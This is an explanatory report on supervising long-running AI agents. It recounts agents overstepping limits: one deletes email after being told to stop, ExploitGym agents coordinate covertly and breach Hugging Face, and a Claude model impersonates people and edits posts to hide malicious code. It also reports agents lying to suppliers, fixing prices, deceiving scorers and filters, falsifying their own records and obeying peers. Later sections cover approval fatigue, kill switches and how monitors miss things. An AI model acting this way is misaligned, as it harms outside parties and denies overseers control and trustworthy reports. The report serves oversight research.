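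An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it.

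This was one incident, and the diagnosis is Yue's own, but it shows why a short trial can mislead. The small inbox never filled the context window, so the trial never tested the step that failed. Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because a summary can't restore what an earlier one left out. If each summary had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular instruction, the instruction would survive ten summaries only about 60 per cent of the time.

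Repeating an instruction in every request keeps the agent from losing it, but an agent under pressure may still give it too little weight and drift.

### Breakdowns in simulated businesses

Agents can also lose track of their task when nothing is pushing them towards another goal. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, tested this in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but a full run can exceed 20 million tokens.

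Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than it started with. Every model had runs that collapsed, often after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming an order had arrived before it had. In one run, the agent decided the business had closed, saw that the daily fee was still being charged, and tried to report it to the FBI as a financial crime. The collapses were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

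Newer models rarely fall apart like this. Andon Labs later released a harder version of the test that simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Andon Labs, its methods included promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to send it, lying to suppliers about competing offers, and, in a version with several agents, trying to fix prices with rival machines. Unlike reporting a $2 fee to the FBI, this behaviour arguably followed the model's instructions, which were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

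### Random mistakes and wrong aims

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the difference. Suppose the engineer gives the same repair to 100 copies of an agent. If they all make the same wrong change, the error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If each goes wrong in its own way, the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

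incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others. They therefore expect capable AI to fail more often through something like an industrial accident than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

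Incoherence, however, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If an older agent has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a newer one has 0.02 and 0.06, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent even though both kinds of error have fallen. Systematic errors can also do harm when incoherence is high, for example if 97 agents fail in unrelated ways and three delete a company's backups to finish the job.

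An agent doing a repair might delete the backups because it mistook them for temporary files. A more capable agent would be less likely to make this mistake. Another agent might recognise the backups and delete them anyway, because its training rewarded finishing repairs. More skill would not prevent this and could make it worse, because the agent would be better at finding ways to finish and less likely to get stuck before it did any damage. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed considerable skill to do so.

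Training for capability mostly rewards completed tasks, so it steadily removes the mistakes that prevent completion. It removes a wrong aim only if pursuing that aim earns less reward than pursuing the right one, which was not the case when the coin-collecting agent was trained. A longer time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent makes fewer mistakes, but very weak evidence that it has better aims.

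Models' aims can improve too, if developers work on them separately. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra attributes the improvement to changes in the training data and in how the model's work was graded, not to greater capability.

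The same document describes a broader simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, in which Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. That is a large improvement, but if researchers then give Astra twice as many tasks, the number of flags will stay about the same. OpenAI also warns that a model's ability to recognise tests limits what these results can show about its behaviour elsewhere.

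An engineer can guard against random mistakes by giving the same repair to three agents separately and comparing their work, as long as none of them can do anything irreversible before the comparison. If all three are copies of one model with the same wrong aim, they may well agree, in which case the comparison won't reveal the problem.

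## What happened when unattended agents went beyond their task?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, nearly all of them copies of one model, began working together without permission. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had also let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

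### From a hacking test to a real attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

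OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products and let some agents work for days. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox without internet access, and intended each to work alone. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

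ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks have no solution because the program can't be broken through the intended flaw. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal software service that all the sandboxes shared. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by 13 July agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

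The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Most of the agents' later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this imaginary check or fool it.

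On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined these with previously unknown security flaws and began running commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator access over several groups of machines. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board, over 90 per cent joined in.

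According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into public view, misused accounts on other services, and later took over part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

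### Eight weeks of warning signs

The behaviour had begun in training, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI records no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet from a run that was supposed to be offline | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
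| 27 June | Agents probed the research network | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service | Responders found a break-in, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Agents continued to work against OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
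| 19–20 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about 55 days after the first sighting in late May to understand what was happening. The runs were unattended, but people looked at them at least three times in those weeks. One team knew about the message board in May, and the responders on 27 June also identified it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it mattered. Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect.

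No supervisor at OpenAI ended the attack either. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour. The first is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In its training records, OpenAI found an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training reinforced this behaviour. Such attempts became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

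The second is persistence on tasks that seem impossible. OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, which is useful when a task has a solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to find the board and take part.

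The third way agents went beyond their task was unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official tool. It believes this training generalised and led agents without the tool to look for other ways to cooperate. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during training, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, became much more common.

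Agents adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company. Another copy of the agent, working on the same test, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other copy had no more authority than it did.

The two accounts differ slightly on the motive for the attack. OpenAI stresses the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. About 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Both are cheating on the test, so the difference matters little for OpenAI's explanation.

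Trying to pass the test doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. To get results that might help the other agents, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and several seem to have ended their own runs this way. This may be another effect of training agents to cooperate, but it still counts against the assumption that separate copies will each look after their own task.

### Agents that refused, and agents that went on

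Some agents read the message board and left. One called the others' activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another vetoed an agent's proposal to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would manipulate a person outside the test. The agent that proposed it obeyed.

More often, agents recognised a limit and crossed it. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found many remarks like this and concluded that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Their training had taught these agents to recognise the limit but not to stop at it reliably.

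None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human to what another agent was doing. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which the agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that there was no user to tell.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI later tested how its normal safeguards might have changed the outcome. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the harness and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript tested. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but they were not running on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security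 team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first result is good evidence that the setup mattered, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the setup. But a hundredfold drop may not be enough at this scale. If 5 per cent of agents attacked infrastructure under the test setup, 0.05 per cent would do so under the production setup, which is still ten agents out of 20,000. A single agent started the main message board. The drop might also be smaller in runs that last for days, or when other agents send messages urging the model on.

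The monitoring result is easier to overrate because, for its review, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. A system updated after an accident will usually do well on that accident. A useful test would also count false alarms, since a security team that receives a hundred alerts a day might have ignored the one about this attack. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June a person received one, identified the cause correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its response rules, monitoring, training and isolation, partly for this reason.

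No outsider has confirmed these tests. The scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards work or how the behaviour arose in training. They thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. OpenAI could also redact the report, though they say the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model itself. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did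 not catch them lying, but are not confident that they would have. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The main events are well supported because they appear in records from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the message board, but the counts of motives and doubts are rougher.

### A second incident, with the internet switched on

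The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

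In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

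AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules, much like OpenAI's impossible tasks. But AISI reports that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole cause.

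AISI described its evidence as mixed and could not say how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. This matters because lying to an invented maintainer in a simulation is part of the exercise. Anthropic had found four earlier incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet.

AISI also cautioned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project.

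In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic treated the incident mainly as a reason to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, the company was analysing the incident in depth, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Loss of control or bad engineering?

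Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, considers the Hugging Face incident in July a serious warning. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In Cotra's personal view, the July incident went more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. Such agents might then tamper with the company's monitoring and recruit later models, while the company hands them more and more of its work. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" but makes no such forecast.

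Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra, who studies at Oxford, reject the idea that such agents form rebellious aims of their own (*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, 2026). They argue that an agent that attacks a company to pass a test has reached the limits of its intelligence. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun. A truly general intelligence, they say, would step back when its plan stopped making sense and ask whether the instruction was worth following.

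This view has some merit. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and newcomers joined in whatever others on the message board were already doing. But some agents declined to take part, and one of them stopped others from emailing a stranger. Archer and Suhendra could reply that refusing also fits a familiar kind of story, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against their view. For Hugging Face, the intrusion was also the same whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

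A more practical version of the sceptical reading focuses on the people and systems around the agents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, OpenAI made several mistakes, each ordinary and correctable: it accidentally rewarded cheating, set impossible tasks, removed the safeguards, left the monitors off and dismissed the alerts.

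The practical reading and Cotra's could both be right about July, but they differ on what happens once developers have corrected the mistakes. If the problem was mainly engineering, agents with solvable tasks, clear limits and working monitors should rarely do anything similar, even as they become more capable. GPT-6 Astra's clean record on OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible tasks fits this. The AISI runs in which agents had a legitimate solution and still attacked people fit less well, though that setup lacked clear limits and live monitoring.

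Cotra's scenario needs agents that hide from their supervisors over a long period, so concealment from people would be stronger evidence for her reading. In July the agents reasoned constantly about deceiving the automated scorer and security filters, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding anything from humans. Mythos 5 did try to deceive a human, but that person was an outsider who was an obstacle to its task. The engineering explanation would be much harder to defend if later agents began hiding their work from the people running them, or kept pursuing a shared project after it had stopped helping with any task.

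Researchers could look for this directly by giving agents long tasks, some solvable and some not, under production safeguards, and varying whether other agents urge them to break the rules. They would also need to check whether the agents realised they were being tested. The research model behind most of the attack won't be available, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers can't access it.

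## What can a human supervisor still do?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with whatever goes wrong. But doing routine work keeps people skilled and aware of what a system is doing. The more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that AI agents now have this effect on their users.

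Decades of research into how people supervise machines have found that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. People also watch a reliable system less closely, and watching passively makes them lose track of its state. Supervision can therefore get worse as an agent becomes more reliable, because someone who sees one failure in a thousand actions gets almost no practice at recognising failures.

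### What supervision requires

To oversee an agent, a person needs information about what it is doing, the competence to judge it, time to respond, the authority to stop it, and attention. All of these tend to shrink as runs get longer.

The record of a long run usually contains the information a supervisor needs, but few people can use it in that form. The evidence that one choice was wrong may be scattered among hundreds of tool calls. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that people can't really perceive what sub-agents are doing, and 63 per cent of those surveyed had doubts about actions that agents claimed to be taking.

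A supervisor's competence fades more slowly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one said "my coding skills are getting rusty". A long run also takes more of the supervisor's time, because someone who returns after six hours has to work out what has happened before judging what should happen next.

Authority gets harder to use as a run goes on, because stopping the run wastes more work. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders traced an alert to the right test but still advised that the test did not need to stop. Attention is the easiest of the five to measure, because agents prompt supervisors so often.

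### How people handle approval requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and the software blog Hyrax reports that they caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

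People's own accounts are only a little better. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

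Reading approval requests carefully may not help if they leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

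Setting rules in advance may protect people less than approving each action individually, even though it gives them time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the two methods with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60 per cent of the seven, while those who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked only about 40 per cent.

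The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions when asked. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rules group, which weakens the comparison. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people review a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the available checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

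Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure also helped participants fix hidden defects in later tasks, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect. With so few cases in the second group, the size of the drop is uncertain.

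### How many supervisors would it take?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, for a total of 60,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so checking all of them takes 500 reviewers. Keeping 500 on duty day and night would require about 2,100 employees working 40-hour weeks. If software escalates only 1 per cent of the actions to a person, five reviewers can check the resulting 600 an hour.

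Safety then depends on what the filter misses. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is seriously wrong, or six an hour, and that the filter escalates 90 per cent of these. Anthropic's own filter caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught so few. If the reviewers recognise half of the bad actions they see, the share that the company stops is:

0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent

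The other 3.3 bad actions an hour, or about 79 a day, go ahead. Even a perfect filter would raise the share of bad actions stopped to only 50 per cent, because the reviewers would still miss half.

The reviewers would also be prone to approval fatigue, since more than 99 per cent of the requests they receive would be harmless. The escalated actions are likely to be the hardest to judge. If each one takes ten minutes to review instead of 30 seconds, the company needs 100 reviewers on duty rather than five.

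Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue, and make sure they keep their skills. A company could also plant known bad actions among the requests to measure how many its reviewers catch. Without this measurement, the company has no basis for the 50 per cent in the calculation above.

### Choosing what a person sees

People can supervise an agent before and after a run as well as during it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers watched the agent work, but they also set limits before giving it a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, none of which requires someone to be there while the agent works.

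Supervisors can use their attention better by reserving their decisions for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints at which the software pauses until a person gives permission or further information. The engineer's agent could read files and run tests freely, but would have to ask before deleting a backup or emailing a client. At the rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's usage data, it would ask only two or three times a night.

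The software first has to recognise which actions are risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue for the human, and that no product yet used it. In Yan's prototype, which classified tools by their descriptions, a rule forbidding one kind of action failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that could perform it.

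A supervisor can also approve a plan instead of each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one simply because they prefer another approach. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, yet Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated plans as faithful accounts of what the agent would do, and passing tests as proof that code was correct.

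A company can also give an agent more freedom as it builds a record of reliable work. Users already do this informally. Jc-aiwiki, summarising Anthropic's figures, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in over 40 per cent but also interrupt the agent more often.

A formal version would need a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 100 goes seriously wrong, a company needs about 300 runs without a serious failure, on tasks like the ones it plans to delegate. The count would start again with each new model. Someone must also have checked those runs properly. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

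Agents can also pause and ask when they are unsure. Overnight, the agent could save its question for the morning and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer. This wouldn't help if the disk were full and no other work could proceed. It is better to find the open questions before the engineer leaves at six and show her in the morning which choices the agent made without her.

### Reports that point to the evidence

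An agent's closing report might describe 40 choices in the same confident tone, including the two that the engineer should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench to measure whether language models can pick out those choices and find the evidence for them. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP.** The researchers took documents describing what programs should do and deleted 484 requirements from them. The model has to find where a program does something important that its document no longer specifies.
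- **SilentSwap.** They made five changes to each program that contradicted its document but still passed the existing tests. The model has to find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace.** They took real sessions between programmers and agents and cut each one off just before the programmer objected to something. The model has to find the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

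Eight models took each part twice, once with the original material and once with an organised version of it. The organising method, called an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, follows fixed rules and needs no training. For an agent's session, it groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, sorts these groups by task and records the source of every item. The table gives the range of the eight models' scores for locating the right evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

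| Part | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

In all three parts, every model located evidence better with the organised material, but the results are still far from good enough to rely on. The FeedbackTrace score is the share of sessions in which the model pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence, so even the best models pointed to no correct evidence in 39 per cent of sessions.

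Finding a passage is also easier than understanding it. With the organised material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code in SilentSwap rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

Longer sessions made the task harder. On the original FeedbackTrace sessions, the average score of three models fell from 0.67 for the shortest third to 0.42 for the longest. Organising the material raised the score for the longest sessions by 0.11, less than half of the 0.25 drop.

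Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex agent and tried it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, an apparent improvement came from training on data that should have been kept for testing. In another, a check on an online service passed only because the agent reused an old saved response. Five cases chosen by the researchers can illustrate the method but can't show how often it works.

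FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it can't show whether models find the ones that everybody overlooks. The study also didn't measure whether people judge an agent's work better with such reports. The reports may not always help, since some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it.

### Stopping an agent in time

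A supervisor who sees a problem must also be allowed to act on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the attack on Hugging Face, sets a rule for the most severe alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. These alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

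This requires people to justify continuing a run, so they pause it when they are unsure. A tired engineer no longer has to persuade anyone before stopping an expensive run.

OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning, so an hour may pass between the first sign and the pause. In that hour, one agent at the rate used above takes 60 actions, and 1,000 agents take 60,000. The July attack on Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to spread, so a pause within an hour could have limited the damage considerably. But an hour is too long if the agent is about to delete a database or send an email, since either takes about a second.

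The longest delays usually come before anyone receives an alert, and a 30-minute limit does not shorten them. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing. OpenAI opened a security incident within about a day of the July outage, but took another two weeks to connect the agents with the attack.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work also requires a safe earlier state to return to. For example, an engineer who halts an agent halfway through reorganising a database may leave the data in worse condition than if she had let it finish.

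### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

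These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues, who study AI law and policy, doubt that the article fits agents. It covers only high-risk systems, which excludes many agents. The Act classes a system as high-risk only if it belongs to certain regulated products or is intended for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that repairs a sales program would probably not qualify. Where the article applies, the supplier must build in oversight measures or specify them for the company using the system. That company must assign competent people and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to implement the specified measures.

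Their deeper objection is that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse what it does. Agents often work too fast for people to follow, and some of their actions cannot be reversed.

However, a law can set a standard that some products fail to meet. If nobody can effectively oversee an agent that rejects job applicants overnight, a regulator could conclude that a company may not sell it for that use. The article would then fit agents well enough, but would forbid some of the uses companies want. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "appropriate and proportionate".

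### When review makes supervision worse

People delegate work to avoid doing it themselves, so too much review defeats the purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that if every command needs approval, a user can't start a large task and walk away. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that business customers who let software decide which commands to approve propose about 25 per cent more code changes. But Anthropic sells the product, and people who already produce more may be more likely to choose that setting.

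Extra review can also make each decision worse, as it did in Anthropic's test, where the testers did worst after 50 requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent. The same cut would leave 48 requests for the engineer's 300 commands, just below the point where the testers did worst.

Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful answers, though. In Yan's study, the people who wrote rules received 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for those who were asked to approve every action, yet the rule-writers approved a larger share of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands.

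The evidence therefore counts strongly against asking a person to approve every command, but it doesn't support removing approval altogether. People look harder when they expect the answer to matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. The engineer could spend two and a half hours approving 300 commands, or half an hour reviewing the plan at six and half an hour reviewing the evidence at nine. The two reviews would probably catch more, provided that the agent can't do anything irreversible between them.

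## Can automated monitors take the supervisor's place?

A company can't afford enough people to check every action of a thousand agents, but it can use software to check them. An automated monitor, usually another language model, examines an agent's work and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can run all night, and its checks don't become less careful after 50 requests. How much it catches depends on the information it is given, and so far the agent's chain of thought has been the most useful evidence.

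### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

Suppose the disk fills up at three in the morning, and the agent repairing the sales program considers deleting the backups. A monitor would handle this as follows:

1. The agent writes its reasoning, for example that the old backups are the largest files and that nobody mentioned them. It then writes a command to delete them, and the harness records both.
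2. Software sends the record to the monitor with the engineer's request and a question, such as whether the agent is doing anything she did not authorise.
3. The monitor returns a score for how suspicious the record looks.
4. If the score is above a set threshold, software blocks the command, pauses the run, or passes the case to a slower check or a person.

Some monitors check each action before it takes effect, which makes the agent wait. Others run alongside the agent, so it could, for example, delete backups before anyone receives an alert.

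The agent's reasoning helps a monitor because a command alone can be ambiguous. Deleting large old files is a normal way to free up space, so a monitor that saw only the command would have to guess whether the agent knew what the files were. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o to check OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking in programming tasks. They found that monitoring o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

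### Why an agent's reasoning might give it away

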